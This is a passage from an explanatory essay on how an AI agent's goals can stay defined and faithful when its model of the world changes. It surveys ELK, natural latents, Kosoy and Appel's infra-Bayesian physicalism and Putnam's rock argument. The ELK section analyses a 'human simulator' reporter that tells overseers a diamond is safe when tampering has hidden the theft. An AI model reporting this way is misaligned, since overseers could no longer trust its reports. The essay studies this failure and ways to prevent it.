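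Another commenter proposed a formal alternative, in which the designers fix one loose model that gives the goal a meaning. They allow only hypotheses that refine this model, and each hypothesis includes a map from its detailed states back to the loose model's states, so the goal is defined under every hypothesis. However, the loose model can never be replaced. If it includes carbon, the agent can consider only worlds where something plays the role of carbon, and if that role is badly chosen, the agent will force the world to fit it.

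### Asking a predictor what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies the problem for systems that learn their models from data. Its example is a vault that protects a diamond. A neural network, the predictor, takes a video of the room and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part of the system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks good. The predictor must have represented the tampering in some form to predict the video correctly, so the aim is to train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

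Humans can train the reporter only on scenes they understand, and two quite different reporters would answer every question about those scenes correctly. A direct translator finds the variables in the predictor that represent the diamond's location and converts them into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. The two reporters disagree only when a plan is too clever for people to follow, and then the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe whenever it looks safe.

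Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would separate a model that reports what the predictor knows from a "human simulator", which reports what a human would conclude. A human could operate the vault, secretly tamper with it, and label the result herself. But a human simulator that reasoned as well as possible with human concepts would detect the tampering too, so it would also match her labels. AI assistants could teach people new science so that they could label harder cases. Developing that science might take far more computation than training the predictor, just as a network that predicts how proteins fold may take less computation to train than one that can explain why they fold that way.

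The last option was to search directly for the changes to the human's model that would let people predict best. In the worst case, the best model has no variables for diamonds or robbers, and people who adopted it would know how to label only the raw video. The report calls this part of the problem ontology identification, the task of finding how a learned probabilistic model corresponds to the human one. Its standard example is a person who thinks of solid objects and an AI that models atoms. The researchers were more worried about messy mismatches, in which the AI's variables are neither finer nor coarser than human concepts and may have no short explanation.

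Since the data cannot separate the reporters, the researchers considered training penalties that would favour the direct translator. A penalty on complexity would do so only while the translator's dictionary is smaller than the whole model of a person that a human simulator must contain, and the dictionary grows with the predictor. Suppose that the human's model takes a million bits to describe, and that each layer of abstraction between it and the predictor's model adds 300,000 bits to the dictionary. Training would select the translator with three layers, when the dictionary takes 900,000 bits, but the human simulator with four, when it takes 1.2 million.

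A penalty on computing time is more likely to work, because the translator can reuse the predictor's computations. It could still fail if reasoning in the human's model takes little computation on the training examples. The report leaves the idea open for further research.

Another idea is to favour reporters that draw on early stages of the predictor's computation, on the theory that the predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera will show. This fails if a competent robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering is complete, it is certain that humans will believe the diamond is safe, although the theft has not yet happened. A reporter that stops at the first conclusion about either the diamond or what humans will believe will answer that the diamond is safe. ARC's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up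 to the report, considers proposals to detect a human simulator by how easily it could be adapted to other tasks, such as predicting other things about people. These fail if training produces a scrambled version of the simulator that gives the same answers but is useless for anything else.

These counterexamples are hypothetical. The researchers looked for any case in which a strategy could fail, however unlikely, so the counterexamples do not show that training would usually produce a human simulator. They do show that a goal stated through the reporter's answers can be defined everywhere and still not be faithful. The failure also begins just where people can no longer check the answers. Even the good outcome, a direct translator, is possible only if each human concept is some function of the predictor's variables.

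### What automation from a finite dataset would imply

A reply to ARC's report considers what would follow if an algorithm could do ontology identification automatically from a limited set of human labels. It assumes that the algorithm is safe, meaning that its reporter never answers yes to a question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, when the truth is no. It also assumes that the algorithm generalizes, meaning that its reporter correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the set that humans can label.

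People can then run the algorithm repeatedly. Each new yes is certain to be right, so they can add it to the labelled set, train another predictor and obtain a reporter that covers a few more cases. If they can always find a predictor with the necessary internal computation, the process can stop only when no cases are left. A finite set of easy answers would then have produced a reporter that judges every case correctly, including cases that require changing the concept itself.

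According to the reply, this is suspicious because changing a concept usually involves values. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a dog into its mirror image. Every organ would look normal, but the dog would starve because it could not digest any food on Earth. Rotating or moving the dog does no harm, and neither does replacing a diamond with its mirror image. To stop extending the word "healthy" at the right point, an algorithm would need information about what we want from dogs, which a dataset of simple factual answers does not contain.

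The argument is informal. The reply presents it as a step towards an impossibility result, but does not prove that result or show that the process eventually covers every case. If humans could label 40% of cases and the rounds added 20%, then 10%, then 5% and so on, the total would never pass 80%. Commenters gave a stronger answer, which was to have the reporter answer only questions with clear answers and reply "ambiguous" to the rest. A planner could then choose only plans whose outcomes were clear. This would probably be enough to guard a diamond in a vault. It would help less after an ontological crisis, when the new physics may have made every case unfamiliar and left an agent that avoided ambiguity with nothing it could safely do.

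### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a concept in one model is certain to have a counterpart in another. They consider two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Their latent variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ, may be completely different. The theory rests on two conditions:

- A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once Λ is known, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
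- Λ is redundant if either part alone is enough to determine it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent satisfies both. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) gives a simple example. Alice draws random green and purple lines on a sheet of paper. She sends Bob a copy with only the green lines, and he adds his own random purple lines. Anyone can read the green lines off either picture, so they are redundant. They also mediate, because someone who knows the green lines learns nothing about Bob's purple lines by looking at Alice's. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for a gas in equilibrium. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and the detailed states of two distant chunks are nearly independent given that temperature.

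The main theorem assumes that Λᴬ and Λᴮ both mediate. Alice can then guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is also redundant. Redundancy is sufficient because X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's variable, so his variable must determine anything that can be read off both parts. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable. It mediates trivially, since nothing about X₁ remains uncertain once X₁ is known. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂.

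A small example shows what goes wrong without redundancy. Let X₁ be a fair coin flip and X₂ a noisy copy that agrees with it 90% of the time. Alice uses X₁ as her latent variable and Bob uses X₂. Both variables mediate and both agents make the same predictions, but knowing Bob's variable still leaves about 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about Alice's. No better choice of variable could give Alice an exact guarantee. All four combinations of X₁ and X₂ can occur, so the only variable that X₁ and X₂ each determine exactly is a constant, and a constant does not explain why X₁ and X₂ usually agree.

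The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are slightly violated. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, recording whether heads or tails was more common, and then doing the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results will nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. If all biases are equally likely at first, knowing every flip in one batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the other. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side is more common in a batch. This matters for stability because slight violations of the conditions cause only slight uncertainty about what a concept refers to.

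The result is a step towards solving the diamond problem. Let X₁ and X₂ be measurements of the two halves of a stone. Testing either half shows whether the stone is diamond, so this fact is redundant. The proof only requires the variable that Alice wants to translate to be redundant, so it still applies even though this fact does not mediate (the halves also share a temperature and other properties). Any new theory whose variables explain everything the measurements have in common must therefore determine whether the stone is diamond, even if the theory does not include carbon atoms. The agent can compute the answer by using the new theory to simulate measurements of one half of the stone and applying its old test for diamond to the result.

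This only works if both theories make the same predictions about observables that they both describe, such as instrument readings. Wentworth and Lorell describe the gas in terms of the low-level states of its chunks, but a change of physics may replace those states, so the two theories may not share them. Like de Blanc's method, the theorem can't handle facts that don't affect the readings, such as whether the banknote in the locked drawer is genuine.

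The theorem covers only the parts of the world where the old model's predictions still hold, and an agent usually changes its model because some of those predictions were wrong. There, the goal is defined and faithful, up to the size of the errors. An agent that set out to turn most of the universe into diamond would soon create conditions that its old theory never predicted correctly. The new theory's variables must also fully explain the connection between the two observables, and the messy predictors that worried Christiano and colleagues might not have such variables.

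It is also uncertain how many of the things people value are natural latents. A natural latent need not exist, as the noisy coin shows. The argument for expecting them in practice is that they are useful to an agent with limited memory, because each contains the least information that will explain the connection between the observables. In June 2026, *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post by a reader working through the theory, criticized the shortage of worked examples and the hand-waving between the mathematics and the examples that did exist. A follow-up, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, discusses the theory's representation of the concepts in a mind as parts of a probabilistic model.

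A commenter on the June post suggested testing the theory on chairs. Stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats share little physical structure, but one person can sit on any of them. If "chair" is a natural latent, it must be one over observations that include people and what they do, so a new model would have to predict how people behave as well as how wood and steel do. Health and friendship are probably more like chairs than like temperature in this respect.

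## Goals stated as facts about computations

Translating an old goal into a new model and searching the new model for the goal's objects can both fail if the new model contains nothing that matches those objects. Kosoy and Appel try to avoid this by stating goals in a vocabulary that they expect every model to share. They call their stance computationalist, meaning that value belongs to the computations that physical processes carry out, not to the processes themselves. On this view, an agent that wants diamonds wants the world to run programs that simulate the physics that defines diamond.

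### Computational universes and manifest facts

The framework starts with a finite list R of programs, each of which outputs a symbol from a finite alphabet Σ. A computational universe, written y, assigns one output to every program on the list. The set of all computational universes is Γ = Σ^R, so ten programs with two possible outputs each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 computational universes. The correct one assigns every program the output it really produces. (Some programs never finish and so have no true output, but Kosoy and Appel remark that this does not matter much.) An agent with limited computing power does not know which computational universe is correct, just as a person does not know the answer to a long multiplication before doing it.

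A goal also has to depend on what the physical world is like. Kosoy and Appel represent this with the set α of all computational universes compatible with the state of the physical world. If a program has the same output in every member of α, that output is a manifest fact, and the world runs the program. If α allows every possible output of the program, whatever the other programs output, nothing in the physical world depends on the program's output.

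Kosoy gave a small example in a reply to a reader. An agent has no memory and can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. One program computes its decision when it sees red, and another computes its decision when it sees green. The agent can either stay (S) or leave (L), so there are four computational universes, SS, SL, LS and LL, where the first letter is the decision in a red room and the second is the decision in a green room. The agent's source code makes it stay in red rooms and leave green ones, so SL is the correct universe.

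If the world contains the agent in a red room and no green room, then α is {SL, SS}. An agent that left red rooms would soon leave this one empty, so the physical world rules out LS and LL. It does not rule out SS, because the agent is never in a green room and nothing depends on what it would do there. The table gives α for each combination of rooms, along with the losses for an agent that likes both rooms but prefers red:

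| What the agent sees | α | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both rooms | {SL} | 0 |
| Only a red room | {SL, SS} | 1 |
| Only a green room | {SL, LL} | 2 |
| Neither room | {SS, SL, LS, LL} | 3 |

Some sets do not correspond to any list of programs that the world runs. For example, if α is {SL, LS}, the physical world depends on whether the agent would act differently in the two rooms, but not on what it would do in either. Kosoy and Appel call this entanglement between computations. The loss function must cover such sets too.

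The loss function takes a pair (y, α), with y in α. In the example there are 4 × 2³ = 32 such pairs. Including y allows the goal to depend on programs that the world does not run. An agent that sees only a red room might still care whether it would have left a green one. Such an agent could give different losses to (SL, {SL, SS}) and (SS, {SL, SS}), even though both pairs describe the same physical situation.

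The pair contains no physical state. Kosoy points out that it matters whether the agent sees the red room, but not where it is at the time. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.25 to an atomic hypothesis under which it will see both rooms, and 0.75 to a quantum hypothesis under which it will see only the red one. The hypotheses share no physical states, but the agent can still average their losses to get an expected loss of 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Kosoy and Appel also average last. An operation called the bridge transform first works out the manifest facts under each hypothesis separately, and then the agent discards the physical states. (In the full theory, a hypothesis may leave a range of possibilities for α.) AIXI can similarly average rewards across unrelated programs, but a reward is only an input to the agent, while α describes the world outside its sensors.

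### Earlier goals about programs

Wei Dai proposed a goal about programs in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which introduced what is now called updateless decision theory. He describes an AI as a decision algorithm S that takes its memories and sensory data as input X and chooses an output Y. This choice has consequences in pure mathematics, because any program that calls S with input X will receive Y and continue from there. An AI with preferences about how such programs run can therefore choose its output to satisfy them. Dai treats the physical universe as one of these programs, with the AI running inside it.

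The AI's programmers would give it a fixed list of programs, including every program that our universe might turn out to be, and a utility function over the programs' execution histories, which are complete records of how they run. One of Dai's examples, counterfactual mugging, shows what it means for the list to be fixed. An AI has $100, and a being called Omega flips a coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the AI for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the AI $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the AI would have paid on heads.

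The AI's utility function gives the two runs equal weight. If Omega predicts perfectly, an AI that pays ends up with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An AI that refuses ends up with $100 either way. Dai's AI pays even after it has seen heads, because the run with tails still counts in its goal. Evidence affects what the AI does in response to each input, but it never removes a program from the list.

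New physics cannot leave this goal undefined as long as the true physics is on the list, but the utility function is hard to write. Dai called it a major open problem to translate preferences about the physical universe faithfully into preferences about a program. *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011) points out that nobody knows the true physics yet, and that a programmer would probably struggle to find people or paperclips in the record of how an unfamiliar physics program runs. The post suggests attaching value to finite strings of bits instead, and having the agent make the preferred strings more probable under the universal prior, which favours strings that short programs can produce. This gives the goal a fixed domain, but someone would still have to find strings that stand for what people want.

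Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, kept much less fixed than Dai, since his goal depends on a single specified computation. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a process that determines what to value, instead of specifying the values directly. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, Christiano's process consists of a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's utility function is whatever utility function the brain comes up with. The post compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is exact even though n would be very hard to compute. The AI does not have to find a human in its model of physics to know its goal, because the definition already includes a model of a human brain.

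Christiano claimed only that this was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate way to control an AI. Readers worried mainly that an AI might become able to gain power before it could reason about such an abstract definition, and that it might find indirect ways to influence what the simulated person decides. The AI's choices can affect that decision because the simulated person may think about what the AI will do.

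Defining a goal by reflection does not by itself fix the goal's domain. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good the writer would judge it after idealized reflection. This function takes possible worlds as inputs, so someone must still describe a world of quantum fields in terms the writer can understand.

Kosoy and Appel add α to these earlier ideas. Dai's programs run as mathematical objects whatever happens physically, and he suggests that an AI should by default allow for the possibility that every mathematical structure exists. But most goals depend on what the physical world contains. A program that simulates a diamond has the same output whether or not there are any diamonds, and the program's existence alone doesn't satisfy an agent that wants diamonds. With α, the agent's goal can depend on whether the world runs the program.

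### The objection to axiological maps

A more familiar solution is to keep the goal in one ontology that people understand and require every hypothesis to include a map into it. Kosoy and Appel write this map as ν: Φ → Φ₀, where Φ is the set of physical states in the hypothesis and Φ₀ is the "axiological" ontology, in which the agent's values are defined. They reject this solution because the map is essentially a bridge rule and has the same problems.

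A bridge rule connects a physical theory to an agent's observations and actions. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that physicists' theories are simple and elegant but do not directly predict what someone will see if they turn their head two degrees to the right. An agent like AIXI needs hypotheses that predict its inputs, so each one must contain the laws of physics and a bridge rule that translates them into, for example, camera pixels. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule probably takes more information to describe than the laws do.

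Once a hypothesis contains a bridge rule, it can refer to the agent's observations with almost no added complexity. Kosoy's example is a towel thrown over the camera, which turns all the pixels black. The agent might consider a hypothesis in which physics is normal until every pixel is black, and then the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes. A physicist would dismiss this, because "all the pixels of this camera are black" is very complicated to state in terms of fundamental physics. But the agent can state it simply using the bridge rule, so the hypothesis is only slightly more complex than the ordinary one and gets a substantial probability.

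A map to an ontology of value does the same for events that matter to the agent's goal. If Φ₀ contains paperclips, a hypothesis might need only 20 more bits to include the rule that the fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red. It would then start with about a millionth of the weight of the same hypothesis without the rule, and no observation would change that ratio while any paperclip was another colour. An agent that wanted red paperclips might therefore keep a few grey ones, in case painting the last one changed the laws of physics. If the rule had to be stated in terms of quantum fields, it might take millions of bits, and the hypothesis would have negligible weight.

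Someone could also exploit the map deliberately. Kosoy and Appel imagine a superintelligent agent in a hypothetical universe that wants to influence ours. It could arrange the microscopic matter of its universe so that a very short map turns it into a picture of our universe, including our paperclips. The true hypothesis about our universe needs a long map. If the false one is 100 bits shorter overall, our agent will consider it about 10³⁰ times more likely. The distant agent could then alter the picture whenever it chose, to make our agent do what it wanted. Kosoy and Appel call this an acausal attack because no signal passes between the universes. Arbital credits Christiano with a problem that poses a similar threat, in which superintelligences could determine the most probable cause of an agent's labelled pictures.

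*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* defines values in a fixed model but does not specify the map from the world to that model. The model might be the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules, or the "innate" model of people and their emotions that humans are born with or acquire in early childhood. The agent cares about anything that has a simple decoding into the model. Such a decoding is also a map to an ontology of value, and the agent favours it for its simplicity, so the proposal seems open to the same attack.

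Kosoy and Appel's agents do not need bridge rules to interpret their observations. Kosoy told Filan that an agent's hypotheses describe the universe from a bird's-eye view, and the agent looks for places where the universe runs the agent's source code. The agent should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there. A hypothesis in which physics changed whenever the agent saw only black would have to single out the agent's program, and Kosoy and Appel estimate that this would take about as many bits as the source code contains. By the same reasoning, the protection against such hypotheses should be weaker for goals about very short programs, such as the rules of the Game of Life.

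They do not claim to have eliminated acausal attacks. They expect the false hypotheses to no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one, which should make it possible to defend against the attacks. They also expect their agents to learn faster because their hypotheses are simpler, but they had not yet proved this when they published the theory.

### An argument with five premises

Kosoy and Appel do not set out their case as a list of premises, but it depends on five claims:

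1. A goal stays defined if its domain, the set of things it assigns values to, never changes.
2. The set of physical states changes from one hypothesis to another.
3. The set of possible facts about computations does not change.
4. Every hypothesis settles, or at least limits, which of these facts are manifest.
5. What the agent values can be stated in terms of these facts.

If all five are true, an agent can adopt any new physics without rewriting its goal.

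Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. A function has a value for everything in its domain, so an agent can calculate an expected loss whenever its hypotheses assign probabilities to the things in that domain. AIXI's goal is an example, since its domain is a fixed set of sensory inputs. A bridge law can sometimes keep a goal defined without a fixed domain.

A fixed domain does not by itself make a goal faithful, as AIXI-atomic shows. For the domain to be useful, the true hypothesis must also be able to describe it, and it must contain what the designers meant. Premises 4 and 5 cover these requirements.

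The history of physics is the best evidence for premise 2. The states of a Newtonian system are the positions and velocities of its particles, and those of a quantum field are quite different. Kosoy and Appel account for this by defining a hypothesis as a pair (Φ, Θ), where Φ is the hypothesis's own set of physical states and Θ is a joint belief about those states and the outputs of programs.

A reader of the theory suggested treating ontologies as mutually exclusive cases within a broader notion of possibility. The agent could then define its goal over a single set containing the physical states of every ontology. Kosoy and Appel similarly justify averaging over hypotheses by treating the hypotheses' state spaces as separate parts of one larger space. This works for beliefs but helps much less with values, because someone would have to assign a value to every state in every ontology, including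 ontologies nobody has thought of yet. The domain would be fixed in principle, but the designers could not write down a goal over it.

The same reader asked how the framework translates across ontologies. The reply was that the translation comes from computationalism, and that infra-Bayesianism is only one part of a particular way of carrying it out. An infra-Bayesian agent represents its beliefs as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the action whose worst expected result across the set is best. It needs a set because it cannot assign definite probabilities to some parts of the computational universe, such as what its own source code will output.

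Someone could therefore reject infra-Bayesianism and still want to state goals in terms of computations. They would need another way to establish premise 4, and Kosoy argues that ordinary probability will not work. Whether the universe is running a program is a meaningful question only if the agent is uncertain about the program's output. If the agent is certain of the output, as with 2 + 2, every state of the world it considers possible is compatible with only that output, so the program always counts as running. Kosoy says that even when the agent is uncertain, using definite probabilities leads the method to conclude that more or less every program is running.

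Premise 4 would be false if some accurate theory of physics put no limit on which computations the world runs, or if two equally accurate descriptions of the same physics contradicted each other about which ones it runs. Kosoy and Appel's method gives only a one-sided limit. It can establish that the world runs a program, but never that the world does not, because a more detailed description might reveal features that depend on more programs. Premise 3 would be false if an agent could discover a kind of computation that its list of programs could not represent, such as a physical process that no program can reproduce.

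Kosoy acknowledges that her theory assumes its solution to the ontology problem. It solves the problem "by asserting" that the correct ontology consists of the pairs of y and α, and it uses further constructions to translate other ontologies into this one. She said this in reply to a reader who asked what physical states contribute, since the agent discards them before it evaluates its loss. Physical states are not there to solve the ontology problem, she explained, and she thought the theory might even do without them by starting with a simplicity prior over claims about computations. But the right prior is an open problem, and specifying it may require physical states.

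Designers who state a goal in terms of diamonds or people must therefore still translate it into facts about programs. The advantage over de Blanc's method is that they do this only once, not each time the agent changes its model of physics, and can use theories they already understand. This moves much of the difficulty into premise 5, because anything the translation leaves out will be missing from the goal under every hypothesis.

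Unlike goals translated by other methods, Kosoy and Appel's loss functions can depend on things the agent never observes. For example, de Blanc's criterion cannot distinguish the banknote in the locked drawer from a forgery. But the two notes have different pasts, and simulating the printing of the note is a different computation from simulating the forger's work. If the world runs one of these computations and not the other, a goal could in principle distinguish between the notes.

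Premise 5 would be false if two worlds ran the same computations but differed in something the agent cared about. They might differ, for example, in how many times something happens. In the example, α is the same whether the agent sees one red room or ten identical ones, because α records only whether the world runs a program, not how often. If the goal were for the agent to see as many red rooms as possible, the list would need another program whose output depended on the number of red rooms.

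Another case is a mother who wants her daughter to have a happy afternoon and does not much care about an exact duplicate of the girl in a distant galaxy. If one girl is having a happy afternoon and the other is asleep, the world runs the same two programs whichever one is her daughter. Unless some further program represents the difference, she cannot state her preference in terms of y and α. A computationalist might reply that she has no good reason to prefer one girl to the other, but that would be an argument for changing her goal.

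## Deciding which computations a physical world runs

Premise 4 requires every hypothesis to determine, or at least limit, which computations the physical world runs. An old argument in the philosophy of mind threatens this premise. If people can interpret any physical object as running any program, then every world runs every program, and an agent that wants the world to run a simulation of a diamond already has what it wants.

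### A rock that runs every program

The philosopher Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, and offered a proof. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for which state comes next. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof and replies to it. Putnam's example automaton alternates between states A and B, so in seven steps it goes through ABABABA.

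Putnam's example is a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation constantly reaches it from outside, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same microscopic state twice. Let s₁ be the set of states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second, and so on up to s₇. Putnam labels every state in s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ as A, and every state in s₂, s₄ and s₆ as B. Under these labels the rock goes through ABABABA, and other labels would give any other sequence. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reached a similar conclusion, though Chalmers considers his argument much less detailed. Putnam was attacking the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right program, since that theory would imply that a rock has a mind.

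Chalmers replies that the labels describe only one run. A system that implements the automaton must go to a B state whenever it is in an A state, however it got there. The rock does not meet this condition, because slightly different weather might have moved it from an A state to one with no label. An implementation must also have states that correspond to transitions the automaton didn't make on that run, and the rock has none. For example, if the automaton's rule sends state C to state D, the rock must have a state that corresponds to C and would lead to one that corresponds to D.

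This condition is easy to meet for automata without inputs. Chalmers proves that a system can implement all of them if it has a clock (a part that reliably goes through a fixed series of states) and a dial (a part that stays in whatever position it starts in). The clock's states stand for a run of the automaton, and the dial's position determines which state the run starts from.

Adding inputs makes the condition harder to meet, but it is still too easy. One machine might output zero for every number it receives. Another might do a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime, then output zero either way. Chalmers shows that the simple machine implements the complicated one if it also has a dial and a record of its inputs. He finds this very counterintuitive and solves it by requiring internal structure. The automaton's state becomes a list of components, and each must correspond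 to a separate region of the physical system and change as the rule requires. Very few physical systems have the right structure to implement a complex automaton of this kind.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, meaning the series of states it actually goes through. Chalmers had already conceded that Putnam's labels capture a trace, so the remaining dispute is whether implementation requires more than that. According to Shagrir, the available theories of implementation also allow one system to implement several different complex automata at once. This may be a problem for a theory that identifies each mind with an automaton, but it is less of one for an agent's goal, which can allow a world to run many programs as long as it does not run all of them.

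### Dependence instead of labels

Kosoy and Appel's test uses counterfactuals rather than labels. Kosoy told Filan that the universe runs a program when the counterfactuals for the program's different outputs look physically different. Suppose a program checks whether some very large number is prime. Only one answer is mathematically possible, but an agent that has not done the calculation can consider both. If a computer down the hall is running the program, what its screen shows will depend on the answer, while the rock will be the same either way.

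Putnam's labels don't help the rock pass this test, because he chose them after working out what the automaton would do. If the automaton had behaved differently, he would have put different labels on the same rock. The machine that always outputs zero also fails to run the prime calculation, even with a dial and a record of its inputs. The record contains the numbers it received and would be the same whether or not they were prime.

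An agent can find itself in the world by the same method. In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers its own program with a red room as input, and supposes first that the program outputs "lift the left hand" and then that it outputs "lift the right hand". If the world would differ between these two cases, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

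The triviality objection still applies in a milder form, because the dependence is part of the hypothesis. The definition doesn't exclude a hypothesis under which the rock's microscopic state depends on whether the number is prime. Kosoy told Filan that the agent should begin with a prior that allows any such connection and let evidence narrow it down. The agent can compare a computer's screen with the results of other calculations, but it can do little of this with a rock, so the main thing that counts against the strange hypothesis is that it takes more information to state. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on the prior, and in 2021 Kosoy and Appel still listed a natural simplicity prior for their hypotheses as future work.

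### Judging a set of distributions by its worst case

To compare the two outputs of a program, the agent needs to consider each one without giving it a definite probability. An infra-Bayesian agent can do this because its belief is a set of distributions. Averaging over the set would turn it back into an ordinary Bayesian agent, which can fail in a case Kosoy described to Filan. The agent observes a long sequence of bits. One of its hypotheses about the even-numbered bits is correct, but it knows nothing about the odd-numbered bits and assumes they are fair coin flips. If a third of the odd bits are ones, this mistake can stop the agent from learning the truth about the even bits. An infra-Bayesian agent can allow the odd bits to have any distribution, so its set includes the true distribution and it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worst case in that set.

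Kosoy and Appel call the members of these sets contributions. A contribution assigns a number to each possibility, like a probability distribution, but the numbers may add up to less than 1. If a contribution is in the set, so is every contribution that assigns no possibility a larger number. The set also contains every mixture of its members. The agent evaluates a loss function L using the member θ of the set Θ that gives the highest loss, so Θ(L) = max θ(L).

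A hypothesis is a set of contributions over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. In the simplest case, the agent is completely uncertain about y but knows how probable each x would be for each y.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes a hypothesis Θ and returns a set of contributions over triples (y, α, x). As before, α is the set of computational universes compatible with the state of the physical world. A contribution θ belongs to the new set if it meets two conditions. Every triple to which it gives a positive number must have y in α. It must also pass the following test for every function s from computational universes to computational universes:

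1. Replace y with s(y) in every triple, leaving α and x as they were.
2. Delete every triple whose new y is not in α.
3. Ignore α. The result is a contribution over pairs (y, x), and it must be a member of Θ.

The set α is meant to capture everything the physical world determines about programs. If two computational universes are both in α, the physical world would look the same under either, so the agent should be able to swap one for the other and get a result its hypothesis still allows. Contributions need not add up to 1 because of step 2.

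Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on exactly when the output is 1. The hypothesis then allows only the pairs (0, off) and (1, on). If the lamp is on, α = {0, 1} would mean that the lamp does not depend on the program. To test this α, let s send both outputs to 0. This changes the triple (1, {0, 1}, on) to (0, {0, 1}, on), which gives the pair (0, on). The hypothesis excludes that pair, so α can only be {1} and the program is realized. If the lamp were on regardless of the output, the hypothesis would allow (0, on) and {0, 1} would pass the test.

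The second result would fail with an ordinary probability distribution. Suppose the lamp is always on and the agent gives each output a probability of exactly 0.5. The lamp doesn't depend on the program, so α = {0, 1} should pass the test. However, if s sends both outputs to 0, output 0 ends up with probability 1, but the hypothesis allows it at most 0.5. Every contribution that adds up to 1 and passes the test has α equal to {0} or {1}, so the program would count as running even though it has no effect on the lamp.

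Some contributions that add up to less than 1 do leave the program unrealized, which may be why Kosoy says only that "more or less" all programs would be running. However, the size of these contributions wrongly depends on how sure the agent is of the program's output. For an agent whose loss is 1 if the program is not realized and 0 if it is, the worst-case loss would be 0.5 in this example. If the agent were 99% sure of the output, the loss would be 0.01, even though the lamp is the same. With complete uncertainty about the output, the worst-case loss is 1, as it should be for a program that nothing depends on.

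### A lamp that partly depends on the program

The two cases can also overlap. Suppose the lamp is bright with probability 0.5 if the program outputs 0, and with probability 0.8 if it outputs 1. The agent still wants the program to run, and its loss is 1 if the program does not run.

| Lamp | Probability if the output is 0 | Probability if the output is 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
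| Bright | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The smaller numbers add up to 0.7, which is the overlap between the two distributions. The remaining 0.3 is their total variation distance, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. Kosoy and Appel prove that for one program with two possible outputs, the highest probability that the program is unrealized is 1 minus this distance. The worst-case loss is therefore 0.7.

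An example of how the lamp might work helps explain the number. With probability 0.7 the lamp ignores the program, and in that case it is dim two times in seven. With probability 0.3 it shows the output, dim for 0 and bright for 1. This reproduces every number in the table, because the cases where the lamp ignores the program add 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.2 to the probability of dim, and the other 0.3 goes to dim for output 0 and to bright for output 1. Other mechanisms would also fit the table, but Kosoy and Appel show that none could depend on the program less than 30% of the time. The worst case for this agent is the mechanism that depends on the program least.

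### Moving to a finer physics

Now suppose the agent adopts a more detailed theory, in which a dim lamp can be in state a or state b and so can a bright one:

| Lamp | Probability if the output is 0 | Probability if the output is 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim a | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Dim b | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Bright a | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Bright b | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

The new theory makes the same prediction as the old one about how often the lamp is bright. But the overlap is now only 0.1, so the distance is 0.9 and the worst-case loss is 0.1. The agent calculated this loss in the same way as the old one, without translating its goal, because the goal never referred to bright or dim. De Blanc's method would have had to match the four new states to the two old ones before it could assign them any value.

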